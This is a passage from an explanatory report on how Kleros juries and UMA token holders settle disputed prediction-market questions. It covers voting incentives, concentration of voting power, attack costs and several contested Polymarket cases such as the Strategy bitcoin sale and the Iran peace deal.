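Kleros had already answered a similar critique. In *Kleros: gaming in justice*, Jinzhe Tan (2022) warned that the focal point may be the simplest answer instead of the correct one. He compared this to a rumor among students that anyone stuck on a multiple-choice question should pick C. If jurors adopted such a rule, each would earn money by following it, and the payments would make the rule seem correct.

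Abeer Sharma, replying for Kleros, argued that jurors rarely face a choice as arbitrary as picking a letter, since even subjective disputes have evidence, written policies and an answer that looks fairer. He also corrected Tan's claim that jurors cannot communicate, noting that they can publish their analyses and have debated cases in chat groups. He wrote that critics had produced no sound empirical evidence of unjust rulings, although Kleros had decided 1,365 disputes by then.

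That number shows that people used the system, but not how often the rulings were right. The pilot contains something close to Tan's false focal point. Eleven disputed images showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. The court's policy required only that an image contain a doge, so on a literal reading all eleven qualified. Jurors accepted two early on and rejected the other nine, and later votes were mostly unanimous. Kleros presents this as a useful precedent that made rulings predictable. The votes also suggest that jurors can become more consistent while moving away from the written rule, though eleven images are too few to show how often this happens.

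Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller infer too much from the existence of a dispute. They argue that parties would not work so hard to persuade voters if the answer were obvious. But a trader with a large position can have reason to challenge even an obvious answer, and posting arguments on Discord takes almost no effort. Predicting how other jurors will vote can also involve the same work as judging the case. A juror who expects the others to read a contract carefully may predict their votes best by reading it carefully too.

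Voting on the merits and voting with the expected majority diverge when a judge knows something that others do not, or expects them to share a mistake. John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* accepts that such contests can go wrong, but argues that the token connects Kleros's rulings to the merits, because people will want to own the version of the token that belongs to a trustworthy court. This gives long-term holders a reason to care about accuracy. However, a juror with a small stake loses little if the token's price falls, but bears the full penalty for voting with the minority.

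Tan proposed an experiment in which two groups would decide the same case, but only one group would have a misleading focal point. Sharma called it a good suggestion. A more direct test would use cases with known answers and pay some jurors for matching the majority and others for being right.

Another approach is to ask judges separately what they believe and what they expect others to say. *Peer Prediction and Schelling-Point Oracles* (George, 2025), a talk by a Kleros researcher, explored adapting a method that chooses "surprisingly popular" answers. Suppose 30% of judges say that the Venetian portrait shows a doge, but judges on average expected only 10% to say so. The method would choose "doge" because more judges gave that answer than expected, which suggests that a minority knows something the rest do not. George wanted a version that attackers could not easily manipulate.

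### What an argument has to do

Under matching pay, convincing a judge is not enough to win the judge's vote. The judge in the first example was already 90% sure of A, and raising that to 99% would not change the vote if the chance of an A majority stayed at 40%. The argument has to raise the chance of an A majority above 50%. Jon, who worked on economic incentives at the Ethereum Foundation, raised this problem with Kleros. A juror might find a good argument for one party but vote for the other because the rest of the panel had not heard it.

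Kleros replied that jurors in an appeal can read the explanations given in earlier rounds, and that the parties should present their best evidence to everyone. An argument that every judge has read, and knows the others have read, can change judges' beliefs and their predictions of how the others will vote. This favors points that are easy to check and hard to misread. A dated announcement from NASCAR would probably persuade more judges than a subtle reading of the rules, even if that reading were correct.

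The same pressure could discourage extreme claims. A party at Kleros must pick an outcome that a group of strangers will each expect the others to choose. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *What can mediators learn from Kleros* (2022) recommends that mediators in ordinary mediation ask a party which single outcome they would confidently submit to a small group of honest, well-informed jurors. This may be more useful than asking what would happen at trial, because people easily convince themselves that they can win over a professional judge.

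An arguer can also change a judge's prediction of how others will vote without discussing the merits. A confident claim that most voters have already chosen one side gives the judge a financial reason to choose it too, whether or not the claim is true. The Ethereum Foundation article describes an extreme version, in which an attacker convinces all the voters that everyone else has already agreed to go along. They then go along too, which makes the claim true, and the attacker doesn't have to pay them anything. At UMA, where a few large holders cast many of the votes, a trader may gain more by giving a believable report of how those holders will vote than by offering a better reading of the rules.

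## Who holds the votes at UMA and what they have at stake

In mid-2026, UMA's voters had staked about 20 million tokens, worth roughly $10 million, and used them to settle disputes in markets where traders had far more money. *UMA Emissions Reduction #3* (Lee), a proposal to cut staking rewards, gives annual rewards of 4.1 million tokens and an annual return of 20.7%, which implies 19.8 million staked tokens. The Barron's article *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports a token price of 51 cents in May.

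### How a vote works

UMA voting rounds last 48 hours. In the first 24 hours, voters submit encrypted votes, which they can replace as often as they like. They reveal their votes in the next 24 hours, and unrevealed votes don't count.

A vote's weight depends on how many tokens the voter has staked when submitting it. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*, people can add to their stake until the submission period ends, so a trader who sees a dispute begin can still buy tokens, stake them and vote on it. Withdrawing staked tokens takes seven days.

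The 65% threshold is a share of all staked tokens, including those whose owners don't vote. If 90% of staked tokens are voted, an answer needs about 72% of the votes cast. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* describes a vote in which Yes received 65.2% and still fell short, probably because some stakers had not voted. The other 34.8% went to "too early", which fewer than 6% of the voters had chosen, so a few large holders were enough to prevent a result.

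UMA also requires a quorum of 5 million tokens. This hardly matters at present, since 65% of 19.8 million is already 12.9 million.

When no answer reaches the threshold, the question moves to the next round, where voters can change their minds. UMA's *DVM 2.0* allows voters to delete a question after four failed rounds. According to Polymarket Guide's *Voting*, no question had failed more than three times, and Polymarket can step in if the delay causes problems.

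In May 2025, UMA raised the threshold for deciding a vote from a simple majority to 65%. This made it harder to force a result, but holders of just over 35% of the staked tokens can now block every answer, whereas before they would have needed about half.

### What a wrong vote costs

A voter loses 0.1% of their stake for each vote they miss or cast on the losing side, according to UMA's *FAQs*. UMA divides these penalties among the winning voters in proportion to their stakes. If the holders of 10% of the staked tokens miss a vote or lose it, the winners each gain about 0.011% of their stake. A voter with $100,000 of UMA staked would lose $100 or gain about $11.

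A bet can outweigh that $111 difference, but only for a voter who has some chance of changing the result. Suppose a voter owns shares that will pay $5,000 if Yes wins, but expects No to win. Voting Yes makes financial sense if the vote has more than about a 2% chance of changing the outcome. If the shares would pay $100,000, a chance of about 0.1% is enough. Small voters rarely have even that much influence, so they usually make more money by following the majority. Someone with 10% of the tokens could decide a close vote.

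The penalties are much heavier for people who don't vote at all. UMA set the penalty at 0.1% per missed vote so that never voting would roughly cancel out the rewards for staking, but the number of disputes has since grown. Devor counted 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. A staker who missed all of them would have lost about 30% of their tokens in a month. At a yearly return of 20.7%, the month's rewards would have offset about 17 missed votes.

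One token holder, replying to Lee, complained that voting had become a daily task that left no room for a vacation. Lee answered that UMA deliberately penalizes holders who don't vote, though a lower penalty might be worth considering. The penalty probably keeps turnout high, but it may also drive away people who have no other reason to follow Polymarket every day, which would leave more of the voting to active traders.

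### How few wallets hold the votes

For *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), the Wall Street Journal analyzed blockchain records of UMA voters' votes and bets. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes, according to a summary in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026).

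Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that Bloomberg found similar concentration over a longer period of three years, in which nine wallets cast roughly half of all UMA votes in Polymarket disputes. A summary on the news site FeedBagel goes further, saying the nine have "effectively gained control" over who wins the most contested bets.

Fewer than nine people may control those votes, because one person can own several wallets. A wallet can also hold tokens for many people, because outsiders can build voting pools on top of UMA's system. The three-year total can hide large changes within that period, and it does not show whether the nine wallets voted together.

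Half of the votes is also less than the 65% needed to win. Suppose the nine held 48% of the staked tokens and always voted together. With full turnout, they would need about a third of the remaining votes to win. But everyone else would have only 52%, so no answer could win without the nine, and they would be on the winning side of every completed vote even if they never read the evidence.

Large holders who are almost always on the winning side could be voting accurately or controlling the result. Nine careful judges voting without consulting one another could have almost the same record, since so many disputes only require checking a date. Large holders could also win often by predicting the majority well, since UMA pays them to match it.

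Recounting the votes without the largest wallets would help to separate these explanations. One April 2026 dispute was over whether a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a cease-fire with Hezbollah. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that 87% voted that it did. If the ten largest wallets had cast half of the votes, all for that answer, 74% of the remaining votes would still have agreed with them. The result would then have been the same without the large holders' votes, although smaller voters may have followed them.

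Large holders can influence a vote before it closes by announcing their choice, though in one dispute a statement from Polymarket had more influence. In March 2026, traders were betting on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Devor reports that the price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents without fresh news, apparently because someone with about 10% of UMA's votes had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to No.

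### Voters who have bet on the result

UMA has no rule against voters deciding disputes about their own bets. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the result.

Barron's found a much higher share. Devor took a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period and used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain records. In 36 of the disputes (72%), at least one voter had an active bet on the market. All of these voters supported the answer that would pay them.

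The gap between 20% and 72% is too large to be sampling error. The Barron's figure comes from 50 randomly chosen disputes, so its margin of error runs from about 58% to 83%. The two analyses may have covered different periods, counted bets differently, or matched UMA wallets to Polymarket accounts in different ways. Both could miss traders who vote and bet from unconnected wallets, so the true share could be higher than either figure.

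Both self-interest and honest voting could explain the perfect match between votes and bets. Someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is Yes has reason both to buy Yes shares and to vote Yes. To tell belief from self-interest, researchers could check whether voters bought their shares before or after the dispute began, and whether those with bets voted differently from those without. A good trading record is similarly ambiguous. DL News found that prominent members of a Discord group for traders had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost. One of them, known as Kylasa, denied any wrongdoing and said that members often disagreed about outcomes.

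UMA founder Hart Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes were "meaningless to the final resolution" because they had not changed any outcome. Even if that is true of the vote counts, conflicted voters could still have influenced other voters. UMA advises anyone planning to vote against strong market odds to do extra research, so a voter who moves the price by announcing a vote can make others doubt their own answer. UMA also warns voters that people commenting on a dispute may be arguing for their own profit.

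Polymarket told Barron's that UMA's penalties create "strong financial disincentives" against voting for a false answer, whatever bets a voter holds. A penalty of 0.1% is too small to be a strong disincentive. UMA itself says that the penalties are minor and that the real protection comes from voters' interest in keeping the token valuable.

Chepkova reports that UMA.rocks, a group to which token holders could delegate their votes, removed a voter known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets where he had bets, but argued that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, because traders have more reason than anyone to read the rules closely, but their bets also give them a reason to look for an interpretation that makes them money.

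### What it would cost to force a ruling

UMA counts on a fall in its token's price to punish a false ruling, and the seven-day delay on withdrawals should stop attackers from selling first. UMA has long assumed that the price would fall to zero, but it concedes that this is "probably not entirely true", since attackers could likely sell their tokens for something.

Liu and colleagues work out how much stake would make an attack unprofitable. Let W be the value of the tokens staked behind a vote, α the share needed to win, and π the most that attackers could gain from a false ruling. The attackers need tokens worth αW. If they lose all of those tokens, the attack cannot pay as long as αW ≥ π, which means that

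W ≥ π / α.

With a 65% threshold and $20 million at risk, the total stake must be at least $30.8 million. A $20 million stake would not be enough, because attackers would need only $13 million of it to win $20 million.

The formula assumes that attackers lose their entire stake, but UMA takes nothing from a majority that votes for a false answer and pays them a share of the penalties from honest voters. The attackers lose only through a fall in the token's price. If the price fell by half, the required stake would double to $61.5 million.

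UMA says an attacker would have to acquire 65% of all UMA tokens. But only staked tokens can vote, and holders had staked about 22% of the 90.6 million in circulation. The table shows how much the distinction between all tokens and staked tokens matters, using the mid-2026 stake and a price of 51 cents per token.

| Who acts | Tokens needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stakers who want to block every answer | 6.9 million | $3.5 million |
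| Existing stakers who want to force an answer | 12.9 million | $6.6 million |
| A newcomer who wants to force an answer against all existing stakers | 36.8 million | $18.8 million |
| An attacker who buys 65% of all tokens, as UMA describes | 58.9 million | $30.0 million |

A newcomer needs more tokens than existing stakers do because each token the newcomer stakes also raises the total staked. Buying 36.8 million tokens would push up the price, so the cost would be higher than the table shows. Existing stakers already own their tokens and would only need to agree among themselves or accept bribes.

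By this estimate, a stake of about $10 million protects against gains of up to $6.6 million, and only if the tokens become worthless after an attack. The market on peace with Iran that Dina described had drawn $345 million in trading. Trading volume overstates the amount at risk because the same shares can change hands many times. Open interest, the total value of the bets still waiting for a result, is a better measure. The stake would still have been too small to protect the Iran market if its open interest was more than $6.6 million, or about 2% of its trading volume.

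Liu and colleagues checked 3,029 past disputes by comparing each market's open interest with the value of UMA's stake at the time of the challenge. The stake was too small in 24 disputes (0.8%). These are likely to include some of the largest markets, so their share of the money at risk may be well above 0.8%.

Open interest probably overstates what an attacker could gain, since few attackers could buy every losing share. But the count of 24 treats each market as if UMA's whole stake protected it alone. Suppose voters have staked $10 million while two disputed markets each offer attackers a gain of $5 million. Each market needs a stake of $7.7 million, so each passes when checked alone. Yet attackers with $6.5 million in tokens could corrupt both and gain $10 million. For this reason, the system Liu and colleagues propose would check all open disputes together.

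### Adding a second tier of review

Under their proposal, voters would settle a market as they do now, but their tokens would stay locked for a period afterward, provisionally 48 hours. Anyone who thought the ruling was wrong could post a bond to have trusted reviewers examine it. If the reviewers agreed that it was wrong, they would confiscate the stakes behind the false answer and use them to compensate traders. The original ruling would stand either way, so traders could collect their winnings without waiting for the review period to end.

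This would work only if someone requested a review and the reviewers got the answer right. If a market was too large for the available stake, the reviewers could decide it themselves.

Voters would also need a reason to risk their tokens, so the system would offer a fixed reward for each dispute and divide it among them in proportion to their stakes. A voter would take part if their share covered the cost of checking the answer.

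Liu and colleagues estimated the reward needed in each past dispute by simulating voters' costs 1,000 times. They assumed an average cost of 20 cents for a voter using AI tools, $1 for about five minutes of human work, or $4 for about 20 minutes. In 99% of the markets with enough stake, the reward was at most about $20, $120 or $480, respectively. All three amounts are below the $750 bond that the loser of a dispute forfeits.

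The rewards are low partly because a small dispute needs only one or a few large voters to back it. So the proposal could make false votes much more expensive and still leave most decisions with the same large holders. The estimates also leave out the cost of the reviewers and assume that anyone who checks learns the correct answer. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude markets with ambiguous rules, where a reviewer cannot fairly confiscate tokens because the question has two defensible answers.

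### The Ukraine mineral deal

UMA's voting appears to have failed most clearly in March 2025, when a market paid out on a Ukrainian mineral deal with the United States before any qualifying agreement existed. Ukrainian officials said in February that the two governments had settled the terms, but a signing planned for February 28 fell through after Trump and Zelenskyy argued at the White House. The countries did not sign a deal until April 30, a month after the market's deadline.

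According to a claim that spread on the social network X, a single holder used three accounts to cast about 5 million votes, or 25% of the total. These figures are at least consistent with each other, since UMA once put typical turnout at 18 to 20 million tokens. The Block reported that Polymarket called the episode an unprecedented governance attack by a UMA "whale", or large holder. Polymarket said the result went against its own clarification, but refused refunds on the grounds that this was not a market failure. But Devor describes another market in which Polymarket refunded traders because it believed UMA had ruled wrongly.

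The case for manipulation rests on the size of that holder's vote, the lack of a signed deal and the profit available to anyone who had bought cheap Yes shares. However, a quarter of the votes could not have decided the result alone, even under the simple majority rule that applied at the time. Other voters with at least as many tokens must also have chosen Yes. Some may have been accomplices, but others may have followed a large holder to avoid the penalty for being on the losing side.

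Some Polymarket users blamed negligence. A hurried voter could have remembered the February reports and decided that Ukraine had already "agreed", especially if they had not seen Polymarket's clarification. UMA's voting site did not display these clarifications until May 2025, in the same update that raised the threshold to 65%. That makes an honest mistake more plausible, though it does not explain why so many voters failed to check whether a deal existed.

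The ruling looks wrong, and a few large holders probably influenced it heavily, but the public evidence does not establish that they acted for profit. Stronger evidence would be that people bought Yes shares shortly before the vote and then voted Yes. The trades and votes are still on the blockchain, so researchers could look for such purchases with the methods Barron's used in 2026.

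## How traders argued four ambiguous markets

Traders have a day or two between a challenge and the vote to persuade UMA's token holders. In the four disputes below, they argued about a teenager's involvement in a crypto token, the meaning of "suit", the date by which a sale had to be public, and whether a peace deal was "permanent".

### Where the arguing happens

Most of the formal debate takes place on UMA's Discord server, where anyone may post evidence or arguments, according to OAK Research's *Strategy sold BTC, Polymarket said NO* (2026). 杨 notes in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that the token holders who debate there do not have to identify themselves or disclose conflicts of interest.

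Traders also argue on X and in the comments under each market, though voters don't have to read the comments. Accrue's listing of the Iran market, *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, showed 4,677 comments when people had traded $204.9 million.

Some traders disclose their bets anyway. Galaxy (2026), an investment company that trades crypto, sent its clients a note arguing that the Strategy market should have resolved to Yes. It disclosed in a legal notice at the end that it held Yes shares. Readers can take that interest into account, which they usually can't do with an anonymous Discord post.

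Traders who argue a case, like challengers, can profit without winning the vote if their argument raises the price of their shares and they sell in time. OAK Research says that prices typically move 20% to 40% during a vote and that experienced traders see ambiguous markets as opportunities.

Traders who know past disputes have an advantage in these debates. Galaxy complains that UMA's precedents are in community archives and Discord threads that most traders have never seen. A newcomer may read the rules carefully and still lose to someone who remembers how voters handled a similar case.

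### What a clarification does to a vote

Polymarket can also join the debate by adding a clarification to the rules. Officially, a clarification is "additional context" that voters should consider, and the token holders make the final decision. Galaxy reports that in practice voters treat clarifications as binding and have never overturned one.

Polymarket said the Ukraine mineral deal ruling contradicted its clarification. If so, "never" is too strong, although some voters may not have seen the clarification. Galaxy's description fits the later cases better.

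UMA's payments help explain why voters follow Polymarket's clarifications. Every voter can see a clarification and knows that the others can see it too, which makes it a natural focal point. A voter who thinks Polymarket has misread its own rule still expects to lose money by voting against a majority that accepts the clarification, so the clarification can decide the vote even if no voter is convinced that it is correct.

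### Barron Trump and the DJT token

In June 2024, traders bet on whether Barron Trump, Donald Trump's youngest son, had been involved in creating a crypto token called DJT. Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive with a fraud conviction, said he had made the token with Barron. Voters who believed Shkreli had reason to choose Yes, while those who wanted better evidence than the word of someone promoting the token had reason to choose No.

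UMA's voters ruled No. Polymarket publicly disagreed and paid refunds, but the ruling stood because the company cannot reverse a result once UMA has finalized it. The blockchain contract had already assigned the winnings to the No side, so the refunds had to come from other funds.

In most disputes over wording, both sides accept the facts, but here the traders disagreed about what had happened in private. A more precise rule would not have helped them find out.

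### Zelenskyy's suit

Traders in the suit market bet on whether Zelenskyy would appear in public in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. Wen and colleagues put the trading volume at more than $200 million, and Galaxy puts it at $237 million.

Traders on the Yes side could cite several news outlets that had described the outfit as a suit, as Protos recalls in *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. According to Wen and colleagues, traders on the No side objected that the clothes lacked traditional elements such as a matching set or a tie. The missing tie is a weak argument, since many people wear suits without one. The lack of a matching set is a stronger one, because a matching jacket and trousers are closer to what most people mean by a suit.

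The two sides were partly answering different questions. The stricter definition is about clothes, while Calvin Hamilton's reading of the criteria, described earlier, is about what the media believed. His reading seems to help Yes, but several outlets using a word doesn't make a consensus, and a voter who required one could vote No because the press was divided.

Traders proposed and challenged both answers before UMA's voters ruled No. Many of those who lost blamed centralized voting and subjective interpretation. UMA co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the result, though he had an interest in protecting the system's reputation. It is hard to say whether the ruling was right, because the rules did not define the disputed word.

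### Strategy's bitcoin sale

Michael Saylor's company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, holds more than 840,000 bitcoin. Saylor had promised never to sell, so Polymarket ran a series of markets on whether the company would sell by various dates.

Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* records the rule as it stood on May 6, before the dispute. Yes would win if the company sold "any of its Bitcoin" before midnight Eastern time on the date in the market's title, and No would win otherwise. The main sources were blockchain records and information from the company, but a consensus of credible reporting could also be used.

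On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 for about $2.5 million. The sale fell within the deadline, but the public learned of it a day after the deadline passed.

#### The money at stake

Estimates of the amount traded vary. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) put it at more than $60 million early in the dispute. Galaxy reported $301 million on June 3, and OAK Research reported about $400 million on June 5. Some of the increase is because traders kept buying and selling while they argued, but the three sources may also have counted different contracts in the series.

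A better measure is how much money depended on the ruling. Galaxy found that on June 3 the ten largest holders on each side had about 120 million shares. Even if that is the total for both sides, one side must have held at least 60 million. Polymarket creates Yes and No shares in equal numbers and pays $1 for each winning share, so at least $60 million depended on the ruling, roughly six times the value of all staked UMA tokens.

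#### The case for each answer

Traders arguing for Yes said that the rule depended on when Strategy sold, that the company was a primary source, and that its own filing dated the sale to May. One holder, known as Surprised-Legacy, had bet $19,610 at about 11 cents a share and would have collected around $200,000 if Yes had won. Galaxy made the same argument and also had shares at stake.

Some UMA token holders argued on Discord that the announcement came too late. Supporters of No also said that Polymarket had handled earlier markets this way, and that accepting evidence after the deadline would make markets unmanageable. For example, a company could disclose a sale months later, and traders would not know how long to wait before paying out.

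OAK Research replied that the dispute process already limits how long voters can wait for evidence. The filing appeared within hours of the deadline, while people could still challenge an answer, so in its view voters should have used it. This rule prevents an endless wait but would make the result depend on chance timing. If someone had proposed No at midnight and nobody had challenged it, the market could have closed two hours later, before the filing appeared.

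Past practice was also mixed. OAK Research cites a market on whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would be out of office by the end of February. No official source had confirmed his death when the deadline passed, and Polymarket extended the resolution period to wait for a credible source. Yes traders in the bitcoin sale market could reasonably ask why it should be treated differently.

The text favors Yes. The deadline applies to the sale, and the list of sources specifies where to look for evidence but not when it must appear. Concern about late disclosures is a good reason to write a different rule for the next market, but a weaker reason to read one into this market after people had bet.

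#### The clarification and the vote

The filing sent the price of Yes from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought around 700,000 shares at roughly 76 cents each, risking $532,000 to make $168,000. On X, the trader described the purchase as a free profit.

At 1 p.m. on June 1, Polymarket added a note to the market stating that nothing had confirmed a sale "within the market's timeframe" and that confirmation from outside that timeframe "does not qualify". Galaxy reports that the price of Yes fell below 1 cent within seconds. CryptoRank describes the note as an appeal to the platform's "operational customs", a different basis from the written rule.

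Traders challenged two proposals of No under the usual process, and the token holders then voted No. Galaxy and OAK Research report the result but not how the votes split. The markets with later deadlines of June 30 and December 31 resolved to Yes without a dispute because the filing had appeared before either date.

Galaxy called the clarification a retroactive rule change and wrote that everyone who bought Yes had "predicted the future correctly". That is true of people who bought in May. Those who bought after the filing already knew about the sale and wrongly predicted how Polymarket and UMA would rule. OAK Research suggested either limiting profits to positions opened before the deadline or refunding those opened after the news. It also said Polymarket could have canceled the market.

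Some large Yes holders made the more serious accusation that Polymarket delayed its note so that well-informed traders could sell their Yes shares to people reacting to the news. The timing alone does not prove this. The blockchain records who sold between the filing and 1 p.m., so researchers could check whether those sellers were connected to the company or had seemed to anticipate its earlier notes.

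#### The lawsuit

Two Yes holders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued in New York state court on July 3. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, the defendants are the two companies that operate Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan, and its marketing chief Matthew Modabber.

The plaintiffs claim breach of contract, unjust enrichment, deceptive practices and false advertising. They want the $1 per share that a Yes ruling would have paid, plus further damages and an injunction. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) quotes them as arguing that adding a confirmation deadline afterward, "in a market this objective", makes Polymarket's promise of predefined rules misleading.

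The plaintiffs have strong arguments in the written rule and in Polymarket's own policy that a clarification must not change the fundamental intent of a question. Polymarket could answer that its note was only guidance and that UMA's voters made the decision. The plaintiffs would then have to show that the note determined the vote, and the collapse in price within seconds is useful evidence of that. Polymarket had not responded publicly when the suit became news, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026.

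### A "permanent" peace with Iran

Two weeks after the Strategy dispute began, traders were arguing about whether the United States and Iran had made a permanent peace. The rule required an agreement which "explicitly indicates" that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or uses equivalent language. An explicitly temporary agreement would not count.

The agreement would qualify if both countries signed or formally adopted a written text, or if both governments clearly and publicly confirmed that they had definitively reached a qualifying agreement. Negotiations and statements of progress were not enough.

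The contract with a June 15 deadline drew most of the attention. 杨 reported $66 million in trading on it when the dispute began. On June 17, The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) put the total at more than $120 million, and CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* later put it at $177 million. If these figures are comparable, well over half of the trading came after the dispute began, when people were largely betting on the ruling. Traders exchanged about $479 million across all deadlines.

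#### One agreement, two readings

The two governments announced a memorandum of understanding on the weekend of June 13. Someone proposed Yes on Sunday night, and others quickly challenged it.

The strongest evidence for Yes was the memorandum's promise of an "immediate and permanent end to military operations". Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had described the deal in similar words. Trump wrote on June 14 that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalized it.

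Opponents replied that the same document gave the parties 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. It left Iran's nuclear program and the sanctions unresolved, and it reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days. A trader whom CTech calls B. lost 100,000 shekels. He had expected the countries to sign something but thought permanent peace was impossible without a nuclear settlement. He was so confident that he kept his shares when he could have sold them at an 80% loss.

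Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300, argued more narrowly that the agreement had to be in writing and that nobody had published a signed text by the deadline. The formal signing took place on June 17, when Trump appeared with French president Emmanuel Macron.

Agniyahu's point about the signature doesn't matter, because the rule also accepted public confirmation by both governments. The 60-day period is a better objection. A Yes voter could answer that the end of military operations was permanent and that the 60 days applied to everything else. A No voter could say that an agreement whose main terms were still under negotiation did not definitively end anything. Both readings are reasonable, but Yes fits the rule more closely because the memorandum uses the word "permanent".

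On June 17, Trump told reporters that the deal was only a memorandum, and that if he disliked it the United States would "go back to shooting at them". Traders who had bet on No saw this as an admission that the deal was temporary. But the remark came two days after the deadline, and voters who had just refused a late filing in the Strategy market would have had trouble accepting a late remark in this one.

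#### A nearly unanimous vote

While the vote was still open, The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power had backed Yes. UMA keeps votes secret until the submission period ends, so that figure must come from the reveal stage, when voters can no longer change their choices. Trump's remark therefore probably came too late to affect anyone's vote. The market resolved to Yes.

NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) counted 565 participants and reported that at least three wallets had bet on Yes and voted for it. Agniyahu calculated that the seven largest voters held 50.3% of the voting power and said that they had effectively decided the market.

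The vote count does not support him. The top seven voters held 50.3% of the votes, so they needed others to reach the 65% that UMA requires. If less than 1% of the votes opposed Yes, at least 98% of the votes outside the top seven also supported it. Removing all seven would not have changed the result. Smaller voters may have followed the large ones, but the count would look the same if they had all read the memorandum and agreed with it.

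Traders who lost said that Polymarket ignored repeated complaints, and some planned to go to court. After the two sides attacked each other again, CTech treated the fighting as evidence that no final peace existed. But the rule concerned what the agreement stated by June 15, and a permanent agreement can still collapse.

### Which arguments won

The table sorts the arguments about wording, sources and deadlines into a few kinds. It leaves out the DJT dispute because that was mainly about whether to believe a claim.

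| Kind of argument | Market | What supporters argued | Answer it favored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the rule | Strategy | The deadline applies to the sale | Yes | Lost |
| Letter of the rule | Iran | The memorandum promises a permanent end to operations | Yes | Won |
| Purpose of the rule | Strategy | A deadline means little if evidence can arrive later | No | Won |
| Purpose of the rule | Iran | Peace is not permanent while the main issues remain open | No | Lost |
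| Which source counts | Suit | News outlets called it a suit | Yes | Lost |
| Which source counts | Strategy | The company's own filing confirms the sale | Yes | Lost |
| Which source counts | Iran | Statements by both governments are enough | Yes | Won |
| When a fact must be known | Strategy | The public had no confirmation by the deadline | No | Won |
| When a fact must be known | Iran | The formal signing came two days late | No | Lost |
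| What earlier rulings imply | Strategy | Polymarket had excluded late evidence before | No | Won |

Arguments based on literal wording or on sources won in the Iran market and lost in the Strategy market, while arguments based on purpose or timing lost in the Iran market and won in the Strategy market. The only argument from precedent in the table won, but Polymarket's clarification also supported that side.

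The table's ten rows cover only three rulings. For example, the three arguments for No in the Strategy market all "won" together, even though the clarification alone might have been enough. The result doesn't show which of them mattered to voters.

In other markets, the source named in the rules can override what most people regard as the facts. In late 2025, traders bet on when the US government shutdown would end. OAK Research reports that the funding bill passed on November 12 and nearly all media considered the shutdown over. The market did not resolve to Yes that day, it says, because the rules required an announcement from the Office of Personnel Management that never came. Protos describes a market on government spending cuts whose rules relied on a tracking website, even though the site's total rested on false claims. Reading those rules literally would have required voters to endorse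 a number they knew was wrong.

Four chosen cases cannot show how often any kind of argument succeeds. Polymarket had recorded more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by early June. These four became famous because a lot of money depended on them, or because the losing side had a good enough case to keep complaining. A random sample would contain many more disputes in which someone proposed an answer too early.

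### Whether anyone changed their mind

An argument persuades voters only if some of them vote differently because of it. The ruling may match the winning side's arguments because they persuaded voters, but voters might also have already held that view, owned shares, or expected others to vote the same way.

The clearest evidence would be a vote that moved between rounds after someone made a new argument, but none of the four cases provides it. Galaxy describes three successive No outcomes in the Strategy market. The first two were proposals from individuals who posted a bond, and only the third was a decision by the token holders on the market's outcome. In the Iran market, more than 99% of the votes in the reported round were already on one side.

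Changes within a round are even harder to see, because voters reveal only their last choice. If someone planned to vote Yes but switched to No after reading a post on Discord, the record would show only the No vote.

Prices are an indirect measure because they reflect how traders expected the voters to decide. In the Strategy market, the filing raised Yes from 10 cents to 80, and Polymarket's note then erased nearly all of Yes's value. The Defiant later reported Yes at 12 cents, so some traders still thought it could win, but by the afternoon of June 3 No was trading at 99.7 cents. Polymarket's short note had much more effect than two days of public argument by people with large sums at stake.

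The best example of voters changing their minds is still the market on a call between Trump and Xi, where dozens switched their votes after Polymarket's statement. Some may have found it convincing, and others may have switched because they expected everyone else to.

Disputes in which no answer reaches 65% would allow a better test, because UMA's voters then decide the same question again. Researchers could compare each voter's choices in the two rounds with the arguments posted between the rounds. Voters in the second round know which side led in the first and can earn money by joining it, so the best evidence would come from voters who moved toward the smaller side after a new argument.

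## Kleros, its randomly drawn jurors and its case record

Unlike UMA, Kleros picks a few jurors at random for each dispute and lets a losing party pay to put the same question to a larger panel.

### One dispute from contract to ruling

Lesaege and colleagues explain the procedure with an invented dispute. Alice, in France, hires Bob, in Guatemala, to build a website for a couple of hundred dollars. A program holds her payment in escrow. She thinks the work is poor, and he says it matches what they agreed on.

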